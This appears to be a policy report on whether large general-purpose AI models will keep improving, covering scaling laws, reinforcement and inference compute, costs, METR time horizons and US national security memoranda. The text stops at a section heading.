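# Will Large AI Models Keep Becoming More General, and What Would National Security Planning Around Them Require?

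## Large general-purpose models and the question a security planner faces

Large general-purpose AI models are computer programs that learn patterns from enormous collections of text, images and other data. People can use them for many kinds of work, such as drafting reports, writing software, translating documents and solving mathematics problems. Most recent progress in AI has come from these models. A few companies build the strongest ones, called frontier models. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was written with guidance from more than 100 experts.

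Governments now buy large AI models, defend against them and plan around them. Planners therefore have to guess how capable the models will be several years ahead, because new models arrive faster than governments can set budgets and construct buildings. In late 2025, four companies released major new models within 25 days. Planners usually ask, "Will large AI models keep becoming more general?" Nobody can answer the question in that form, because it combines several questions that need different evidence. Separating them requires some understanding of how the models work.

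### How developers make a frontier model

Large AI models are neural networks, programs made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are numbers called weights. Developers train the network on examples rather than writing rules of grammar or algebra into it. An algorithm measures the error in the network's output and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Most leading models use a network design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism gives more influence to the parts of the input that matter most for the output.

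Training begins with pretraining. Developers gather material from across the internet, filter out duplicates and harmful content, and run billions or trillions of examples through the network. A language model is trained to predict the next word in a sequence. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not specialized for any particular task.

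Training a model to predict the next word can make it useful to an intelligence analyst, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives a common explanation of why. Internet text records what people produce when they argue, calculate or recall history, so a network that gets better at predicting the text also gets better at reproducing the results of those activities. Many language tasks, such as summarizing and translating, can also be written as a question followed by an answer, so a model can do them by predicting text. Nobody planned this breadth, and the transformer's inventors proposed it in 2017 for machine translation.

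Post-training turns the base model into something people want to use. Developers may train it further on a narrower set of examples, such as radiological images. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task and good attempts earn a reward that adjusts its weights to make similar attempts more likely. Sometimes human raters supply the reward by choosing the answer they prefer. Where the task allows it, an automatic check supplies the reward instead, for example by testing whether a sum is correct or whether code passes its tests. Automatic checking suits mathematics and programming very well but does not suit political analysis, so progress in programming may not mean progress in every field.

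Reasoning models use additional computing power for each answer to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before giving a final reply. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground, and sits dry until drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and justified it line by line. A reasoning model considered pencils, candles and coffee beans, compared each with the clues, and settled on the coffee bean. In 2025, specialized reasoning systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The method sometimes fails by producing irrelevant or repetitive steps.

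Developers build an agent by surrounding a model with software that gives it a memory store, a web browser or the controls of a computer. The software also feeds the result of each action back to the model so that it can plan the next one. The user sets a goal, and the agent then works towards it with much less supervision than a chat needs. Developers therefore distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, filters and web access.

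For most of the past decade, gains in large models came largely from bigger training runs, and scaling laws, formulas that researchers fitted to earlier runs, described the improvement fairly well. Bengio and colleagues report that since the start of 2025, a growing share of the gains has come from post-training and computation at the time of use, although bigger training runs still help. A planner who watches only the size of training runs will therefore miss some of the progress.

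Capabilities can also spread between developers through distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have done this successfully with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier, since it needs a stronger model to copy, but it can give a rival much of a capability without the expense of developing it.

### General-purpose AI and AGI

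"General-purpose AI" refers to models and systems that can perform many different kinds of task without a developer building them for each one. They need not be good at all of those tasks. In early 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture or to recover from a basic error in a long piece of work. The boundary of the category is also unclear. Bengio and colleagues count AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose because biologists can adapt it to many problems. CNAS's *Trump Must Rebalance America's AI Strategy* (2024), a commentary from a Washington think tank, uses AlphaFold as its example of a narrow model.

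Artificial general intelligence (AGI) adds a standard of performance, usually that AI matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. It also lists eight definitions in use. One sets the bar at a typical worker, and another at the best human professionals in virtually every cognitive task. A third is a score across ten domains of human cognition, on which GPT-4 received 27 percent and GPT-5 received 57 percent. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on the world, often a tenfold acceleration of economic growth.

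The choice of definition for AGI can outweigh every other consideration. In one survey of AI researchers, the median predicted date moved by 69 years when the question changed from machines that outperform people at every task to the full automation of labor. Participants in 2024 wargames also gave very different policy advice depending on what they took AGI to be and how much warning they thought they had. An official who hears "AGI by 2030" should ask what the forecaster means by AGI before asking for the reasons behind the date.

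### Continuation and sufficiency

The continuation question is whether capability will keep rising under the current approach. The sufficiency question is whether those gains, if they continue, are enough to reach AGI without a new approach. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the two but treat them as parts of one disagreement, since both concern how far present systems are from AGI. That makes sense for forecasting AGI, but a planner does better to keep the questions separate because they depend on different evidence and bear on different decisions.

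Rising benchmark scores support continuation but are weak evidence for sufficiency, since people on both sides of the sufficiency dispute expect scores to keep rising. Sarma and colleagues would instead examine whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar problems, questions of cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps. Solid improvement there would favor sufficiency. If the models were still brittle despite vast computation, that would favor the view that AGI needs a different architecture. But nobody yet has a good test for distinguishing real generalization from skillful interpolation between training examples.

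Suppose the skeptics about sufficiency are right, and capability rises for another four years and then levels off well short of AGI. The planner still has to prepare for those four years, because systems that fall short of AGI can already matter a great deal in cyberattack, biology and persuasion. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, after testing, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They did not need a theory of AGI to make that decision. Secure computing, people who can test models, and procedures for replacing one model with a better one are worth having if models improve, wherever the improvement eventually stops.

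Some choices do depend on whether the current approach is sufficient, such as how much public money should go to research outside it and whether an intelligence service should plan for a future in which machines do most of its analytic work. A planner can leave these choices open for longer, at least under the slower forecasts.

Even if the current approach is insufficient for AGI, models that become good at AI research might help invent a new approach that gets there. Some skeptics reject this too, arguing that present systems cannot produce the conceptual leaps that a new architecture would need. But expecting the current approach to fall short is not enough reason for a planner to expect a decade of slow progress.

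The RAND study isn't evidence that present trends in investment and improvement will continue, either, because it largely assumes that they will, at varying rates. By its own account, it does not work out the stagnation case in detail, and language models drafted most of its text under human direction and checking. It is useful as an overview of the disagreement.

### Where the paradigm ends

The claim that the large-model paradigm will continue can be proved wrong only if it specifies what would count as a different paradigm. Otherwise, an enthusiast who predicted in 2020 that large models would keep improving could count reasoning models as the same paradigm when pretraining gains slowed. If reasoning gains then slowed and somebody built a quite different system that learned by watching the world, the enthusiast could count that too, because it is also a neural network. The prediction would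 hold as long as anyone made progress in AI, so a planner could not use it to judge whether the chips, staff and buildings that suit today's method will suit the next one.

This report provisionally counts a system as part of the paradigm if developers pretrain a very large neural network to predict broad data, and then improve it with reinforcement learning, tools and more computation at the time of use. To help settle hard cases, the definition also requires that the weights stay fixed between releases.

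Reasoning models fall within this definition. They start from a pretrained base, reinforcement learning shapes their long chains of thought, and the extra computation happens during use. A narrower definition that counted only larger pretraining runs would exclude them, and one could then fairly argue that new methods have already begun to replace the old paradigm.

Agents with memory are also included if the memory is a store of notes that the model reads and writes like any other tool. Such an agent may behave differently from one day to the next, but the model's weights stay the same.

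Models that keep learning after release are harder to classify, and only some are in scope. Developers already update released models with further fine-tuning and connect them to databases of recent facts, which saves repeating the pretraining. These models are in scope because the updates apply the existing method on a schedule. A model that continually rewrote its own weights based on whatever it encountered in use would be out of scope. A researcher could reasonably object that such a model might learn by ordinary reinforcement learning. The reason for excluding it is practical. Testers and security officials approve a particular version of a system, and this kind of model would have no settled version for them to approve.

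The Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, proposed by the Turing Award laureate Yann LeCun, falls outside this report's definition of large general-purpose models. LeCun thinks that models which generate text piece by piece lack a working model of the world and the capacity to plan. His alternative learns abstract representations from observation and does not generate the next piece of data. Engineers could still build a very large version and use a whole data center to train it on broad video. If the definition mentioned only large networks and heavy computation, it would include that version, and LeCun's success would count in favor of the view he opposes.

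According to Sarma and colleagues, even people who think the current approach is sufficient for AGI expect incremental changes to the architecture along the way. A successor to the transformer can still count under the definition if developers pretrain it in the same way, but a network with a built-in symbolic reasoning engine probably should not. Some hybrids will be hard to classify, and someone should decide whether they count before the results are known.

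### Capability, use and wide effect

"AI will be able to do X by 2030" can refer to any of three events, which may be years apart. The first is the arrival of the capability, which Sarma and colleagues date to when a system with it first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is operational use, when organizations put the capability to work in ordinary products and procedures. The third is wide social effect, when the change shows up at scale in productivity, labor markets or relations between states. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

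A technology's benefits can arrive decades after its adoption. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but a large number of users is weak evidence of useful work. In a randomized trial by the testing organization METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools than without them, yet believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The trial used early-2025 tools, and the result may not hold for newer ones. It still shows that a tool's benefits can lag far behind its capabilities, and that users' impressions are not a reliable measure of those benefits. Sufficiently capable systems might also shorten these delays by helping with their own deployment, so a planner should not assume that AI will take as long as electric power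 did.

Different events should trigger different preparations. Defenses against cyberattack and biological misuse have to respond to demonstrated capability, because an adversary can exploit a dangerous model long before it is in general use. A new capability is also the hardest of these events for outsiders to detect, since companies disclose little about the systems they use internally. Labor and education policy can wait for economic data. Within government, use has lagged well behind capability. In June 2026 President Trump gave defense and intelligence chiefs 120 days to revise their procurement so that their staff would no longer have weaker models than the public.

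### How the question entered security policy

That order replaced an earlier one, which first put the planner's question in official form. President Biden issued the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, on October 24, 2024, less than two weeks before the presidential election. The memorandum described a "paradigm shift" in AI that had occurred mostly outside government and relied on large concentrations of computing power and expertise in private companies. It called for agencies to consider urgently how this paradigm in particular could change their missions. It then stated the premise from which the rest follows, that "AI under the current paradigm may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose."

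The drafters conceded that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but supported their expectation with four trends: better algorithms, more efficient hardware, industry's growing willingness to invest, and larger training datasets. The White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024) stated the underlying premise that advances at the AI frontier would be important in the near term. The resulting orders required the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned or renovated computing facilities. They also required the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release.

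The wording is hard to place against the boundary above. The White House defined "frontier AI model" by performance, as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge on public benchmarks or similar assessments, so a system on LeCun's design would qualify if it scored well enough. The definitions don't include "paradigm", and "compounding algorithmic improvements" can cover any new technique. The drafters allowed for a change of method in one place, where they listed model weights among the technical secrets worth guarding and noted that future paradigms may rely on different secrets.

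Jack Corrigan, an analyst at Georgetown University, argued in DefenseScoop's *America goes all-in on Big AI* that officials had concentrated almost entirely on one kind of system, which only a few companies can afford to build, and risked locking the country into it. The CNAS commentary likewise objected to basing most of a national strategy on uncertain projections. Corrigan also suspected that the strategy of building ever-larger models was nearing its limits, though his lock-in argument does not depend on this. Later evidence has weakened that suspicion, since capability kept rising through 2025 and larger training runs kept contributing.

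NSM-25 is no longer in force. After the 2024 election, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) asked whether it would survive the change of administration. It lasted more than sixteen months under the new administration. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* reports that President Trump signed a successor on June 5, 2026. Section 3(f) of that successor, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), rescinds and replaces NSM-25 and its associated guidance.

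The commitment to frontier models lasted longer than the memorandum. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff without delay, and called for a roadmap within 90 days for access to advanced computing, including highly secure facilities. He also wanted several vendors, large and small. This limits the harm if one supplier fails or withdraws, but not if the vendors all sell the same kind of model and the method behind it fails. The word "paradigm" does not appear in NSPM-11, and planners working under it are told to adopt frontier models but given no official view on how long the models will keep improving.

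### Three claims that evidence could settle

The sentence of 2024 has no date, no test and no boundary, and the word "may" protects it from any result. A usable replacement needs all three. It also needs care over the test, because a high benchmark score and a general ability are different things. Kearns collects the reasons: test questions leak into training data, companies report selectively, and trivial changes such as new names in an arithmetic problem can shift a score sharply. So the tasks should be ones that the developer has never seen, and outsiders should do the marking. With that in place, the vague question becomes three claims:

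1. Continuation: by December 31, 2028, a system inside the paradigm will complete projects that take a skilled person four working weeks, without human help and at least half the time, in software and in two other fields of security work.
2. Sufficiency: by December 31, 2035, a system inside the paradigm will perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, across a sample of occupations that the testers fixed in advance.
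3. Use: by December 31, 2030, at least three US national security agencies will run systems that meet the continuation standard in daily operations on classified networks, with records showing that the work gets done faster or better than before.

The thresholds are judgment calls, though the continuation date is partly based on arithmetic. In December 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete software tasks that take people nearly five hours, succeeding half the time. Four working weeks are 160 hours, about five doublings from there. The figure doubled roughly every seven months from 2019 to 2025, so five more doublings at that pace would take until late 2028, and more recent data suggest a faster pace. If models missed the software threshold, progress would therefore have dropped below its long-run rate. The claim would also be false if they met the threshold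 only in software, because they would have become more powerful without becoming more general.

The sufficiency claim fails if no system meets the standard by 2035, or if the only systems that do come from outside the boundary. In the second case, AGI exists but the claim is still false. The year 2035 is a planning horizon, not a forecast. The use claim can fail even if the continuation claim holds, and a planner would then look for the cause in procurement, security approval and staff training before blaming the models. There is no separate claim about wide social effects because they show up in productivity and employment figures too late to guide a purchase.

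## How added computation makes models more capable

The continuation claim assumes that developers can keep turning computing power into capability, whether they use it for pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer inference, the computation done when a model runs. The returns on these uses differ a great deal, and so does who pays for them. The developer pays for training once, while someone has to pay for inference compute every time the model is used.

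### The pretraining law

Pretraining has the longest record. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers score the model by its loss, a number that is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted one formula to their final losses:

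L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable weights in the network), and D is the number of tokens in the training run. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since several words could reasonably follow most sentences. A/N^a is the extra error from using a network of limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set how large these errors are, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. The terms with N and D add up to the reducible error, the only part of the loss that a larger network or more training text can lower.

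Training compute, C, is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The network does roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to process each token. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

An earlier formula led developers to use their compute inefficiently. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The paper recommended putting most new compute into larger models. A developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times bigger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Companies followed this advice and trained models such as GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and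 Gopher, with 280 billion, on only about 300 billion tokens each.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced their disagreement with Kaplan's team partly to the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the adjustments to the weights as training proceeds. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which understated how well short runs could do. To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests despite being a quarter of the size.

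Chinchilla makes a convenient starting point for an example. Suppose a developer makes the model ten times bigger and trains it on ten times as much text. With the Hoffmann constants, the formula gives:

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the size and data |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Tokens (D) | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
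| Error from model size | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Error from data | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Reducible error | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Total loss (L) | 1.94 | 1.81 |

When the developer uses 100 times the compute, the reducible error halves, but the total loss falls by only about 6 percent, from 1.94 to 1.81. This is equivalent to narrowing the choice of next token from 6.9 equally likely options to 6.1. Halving the reducible error again would require roughly another hundredfold increase in compute. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the scaling law, and disappointing gains from the next increase in scale would not necessarily mean that the law has failed.

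Hoffmann's constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the Hoffmann formula did not fit them. One of Hoffmann's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. Rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 had worsened the fit. With the corrected constants, the reducible error in the example falls from about 0.16 to 0.07, and the floor E rises to 1.82. The corrected formula recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, whereas the faulty one implied about 70.

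In *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), another team recovered the data from the chart again and agreed with the advice to scale size and data together, though they found that the original margin of error was more than forty times too narrow. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects to run a model billions of times may prefer to train a smaller one for longer, because it would cost less to run.

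Extrapolation is a more serious problem for planners. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for scaling-law constants that fit each set at least as well as the standard method's. They then extended the formulas to 300 times the largest run. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread arises because the standard method often misses the best fit, but better fitting wouldn't remove all of it. On artificial data, estimates from two fits within 1 percent of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75. A scaling law is therefore good evidence that a somewhat larger run will have a lower loss, but poor evidence of how much compute a run several generations away will need.

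### From lower error to new skills

Planners care about useful skills, which are only loosely connected to loss. They cannot tell directly from the law whether a model with a loss of 1.81 can find a flaw in a firewall. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, collect examples in which benchmark scores stay flat as models grow and then jump. In other cases scores stop rising while the loss keeps falling, and on a few benchmarks larger models do worse than smaller ones.

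Forecasters try to predict a model's test score in two steps. They predict its loss, then use an S-shaped curve to convert the loss into a score. The curve has to be fitted to scores from existing models, so it isn't much help in predicting a skill that no model has begun to show.

Researchers call the sudden jumps "emergent" abilities and disagree about their cause. Some think models acquire knowledge in discrete pieces, so a task that requires several basic skills stays out of reach until the model has all of them. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues build their theory on this idea. Others think the jumps come from marking answers only as right or wrong, which makes gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a model passes a ten-step task only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right 80 percent of the time, it will pass about 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, the pass rate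 rises to about 60 percent, and at 99 percent, to about 90 percent.

If abilities only seem to appear suddenly because of how tests are scored, testers who score each step separately should see a dangerous ability coming. Testers may get little warning, though, if skills really do arrive in discrete pieces. Agencies should ask for step-by-step scores in either case, because collecting them takes little extra work, but it would be rash to rely on them for warning.

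### Reinforcement learning from a low base

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published charts of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The scores rose with more reinforcement learning (RL) compute and with more inference compute. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, compared the two slopes in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* He found that 100 times more inference compute raised the score from roughly 20 percent to 80 percent, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 percent to 66 percent. Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore added about half as many points, so going from 20 to 80 percent through RL alone would take twice as many tenfold increases, or 10,000 times the compute.

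In OpenAI's chart for o3, the successor to o1, the score rises at a similar slope, from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Ord also compared models at different answer lengths and found that o3, with about ten times the RL compute of o1, did as well as o1 on about a third of the tokens.

Developers could nevertheless scale up RL at first with little effect on total training compute, because they had started with so little of it. In Ord's illustration, the RL for o1 used about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. Ten times as much RL for o3 then raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, as xAI's Grok 4 seemed to by July 2025, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability before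 RL could no longer be scaled up with so little added compute.

This also helps explain why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2025, although OpenAI has not published either figure. GPT-4.5 relied on a very large pretraining run. While RL still used a small share of training compute, OpenAI could get a better model with less total compute by starting from a smaller base model and giving it much more RL. A planner who used training compute to rank the two models by capability would probably have put them in the wrong order. But GPT-5 isn't evidence that larger pretraining runs had stopped helping, and once RL uses a large share of training compute, further gains from training will again require more compute in total.

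Ord's estimate of 10,000 rests on little evidence. The main reply to him is *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. It objects that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis and that Ord was reading slopes from a handful of points. Ord found a later version of the chart with a relative scale, which answers part of the complaint.

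Epoch AI's stronger objection is that better algorithms can change the slope. In one experiment, an improved RL method had more than twice the slope of a common alternative. If developers could double the slope of OpenAI's curve, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold and RL would match inference. That experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, so nobody outside the companies knows whether the improvement carries over to that scale. The data also come mostly from mathematics, so they may not apply to work that is harder to check.

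### Longer answers and more attempts

A model can use inference compute for one long chain of thought or for many separate attempts. With many attempts, surrounding software picks an answer by majority vote or by running a check. If each independent attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one of 20 attempts is correct. Somebody still has to recognize the correct answer, which is easy for attack code, because it either works or does not, and much harder for an assessment of a foreign leader's intentions.

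Developers had plenty of room to increase this spending. Even after years of rapid growth in training costs, a ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a penny, according to *RL for LLMs*, lecture slides by OpenAI's Noam Brown (2026).

Ord used Anthropic's models to estimate how much of the improvement in reasoning comes from longer answers. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.6, which does not reason at length, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably derived from it. When both wrote answers of the same length, the newer model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage appeared when it wrote chains of thought about 30 times longer. RL training helped mainly by teaching the model to use the extra length well.

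In another essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord goes further and says the growth of pretraining has "stalled out". That is too strong as a general statement about capability, since Bengio and colleagues found that larger pretraining runs still produced better models.

Ord also roughly estimates how much more of each kind of compute would produce the same gain. Earlier studies suggest that 1,000 times more inference compute helps about as much as 100 times more training compute, which was roughly the increase between successive generations from GPT-1 to GPT-4. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, the same gain would take a million times more RL compute. Ord calls this an educated guess, and an error in any of the underlying estimates could change the result enormously.

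Using more computation to answer a question can also help weaker models catch up with stronger ones. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI describe a Qwen model with only about 4 billion parameters. It matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when its answers were combined in a new way. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A rival that cannot afford the largest training runs can therefore make up part of the difference by using more computation when it runs its models, provided it has enough chips.

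### Better algorithms

Algorithmic efficiency measures the reduction in compute that better methods allow for the same performance. If it improves threefold in a year, a result that took 300 chips last year takes 100 similar chips now. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite annual gains of roughly twofold to sixfold. Widely used estimates put the annual gain at about threefold or about sixfold, but some recent ones range from 16-fold to 60-fold.

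At 3 times a year, better methods would take a little over four years to match the hundredfold compute increase in the Chinchilla example. They would take about two and a half years at 6 times a year, about 20 months at 16 times, and about 13 months at 60 times.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from different definitions of progress. Estimates based on pretraining loss leave out most of what developers now do after pretraining. Estimates of how quickly later developers can match a known capability will be higher, because those developers can use better data and copy a stronger model's answers. The lower figures are the safer guide to how fast the frontier will move, while the higher ones are more relevant to how soon a dangerous capability will spread to a smaller company or a poorer state.

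Further improvement isn't guaranteed. *Algorithmic Advancement in Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study (Price, Alkire and Ahmadi, 2025), identifies two promising routes: generating or selecting better training data, and finding designs that learn more from each example than the transformer does. Price and colleagues expect very large models to keep delivering worthwhile gains if both routes succeed, and smaller systems to dominate the market otherwise. On their account, planners should watch data methods and new designs as closely as the size of new data centers.

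### Tools around a fixed model

A model's abilities can also grow after training if engineers improve its scaffold, the software that turns it into an agent. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model tools such as a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of this kind to discover a zero-day vulnerability, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, according to Goemans and colleagues. Attackers can build scaffolds too. In the fall of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex one around Anthropic's Claude Code. A scaffold costs little compared with pretraining, and anyone can copy it once its design is public.

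Specialized data can have a similar effect. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would. They suggest that a government might see large gains from combining a model with classified material, such as details of undisclosed software flaws, though they concede that outsiders cannot measure those gains. A security agency therefore has to go beyond the vendor's test results and test the complete system with its own tools and data attached.

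Developers later build some of these gains into the models themselves. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a Georgetown University study, traces OpenAI's o1 back to users who had learned to ask models for step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI then trained o1 to reason this way. An agency that pays for an elaborate scaffold may find that the next model does the same work without it. Goemans and colleagues expect simple scaffolds to lose value in this way, but they think complex ones may gain value as the models inside them improve. Agencies would benefit from keeping scaffolds cheap to replace.

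### Whether the cost of use will slow progress

If gains come increasingly from longer answers, the added cost recurs with every use. Ord thinks this will hold back the practical use of AI. His evidence comes from METR's measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a METR chart to work out what models cost per hour of human work. At their most economical task lengths, they ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for the human engineers.

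Costs rose steeply as the models approached their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks, the limit of its ability, and still failed half the time. Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord concludes that the trend in time horizons depends partly on rising spending, and that practical use will fall further behind it. He calls the evidence moderate. The chart covers only a few models, and METR may have overestimated the prices of OpenAI's models.

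Epoch AI replies that Ord looked only at models that were the best available at release. The cost of an existing capability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but reaching that score cost about a third as much.

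Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost of a given AI task generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Cheaper chips, more concise reasoning and distillation all contribute. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* cites faster price declines, by factors of 10 to 1,000 a year depending on the quality of the model. Those figures come from earlier work by Epoch AI, which now warns that they do not account for reasoning models and may reflect training aimed at the benchmark.

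These findings are compatible because developers use each saving to attempt something harder, so the price of a fixed capability can fall while the cost of the best available result rises. At Epoch AI's rate, o3's $350 an hour would drop below the human price of $120 in six to eight months. If an agency had to pay for two attempts per success, the drop would take nine to thirteen months. On that evidence, cost delays wide use by about a year but does not prevent it.

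The delay would grow if prices fell more slowly, and Epoch AI accepts that they might. There may be a size below which models cannot do general work, and heavily distilled models seem more brittle. Much also depends on how the extra inference is used. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes inference sold to outside users from inference a company uses to train its next model. In the second case, the company can run a long chain of thought once and pass some of the benefit on to every user.

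Planners need separate dates for when a capability becomes a threat and when it becomes cheap enough for routine use. A hostile intelligence service with one valuable target can pay $50,000 for a result as soon as it becomes possible, so defenders should plan around the best result available at any reasonable price. An agency that wants to give the same capability to thousands of analysts can usually wait for the price to fall. It should not expect its total bill to fall too, since Ellis-Mohr and colleagues expect cheaper inference to increase demand enough that total spending keeps growing.

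## Measuring the trend in capability and extending it

To predict when AI will reach a given capability, a planner needs a measure that has risen regularly for several years. Two such measures are widely used. METR's time horizon expresses capability in hours of human work, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many test scores into one number. An analyst has to understand what a measure captures before fitting a trend to it, then extend the trend and state how far off the prediction could be.

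### From human hours to a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). For most tasks, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to work as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. For each model, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success, p, on a task that takes people time t:

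p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

The exponent k sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, because a task with t equal to H has a success rate of 1/(1 + 1), or 50 percent.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* illustrates this with GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are also for people new to a project, so an employee who knew the project well might need far less than two hours for a two-hour task.

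METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives that model's horizon as "at least 16 hours". *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20 and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

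### One number from many benchmarks

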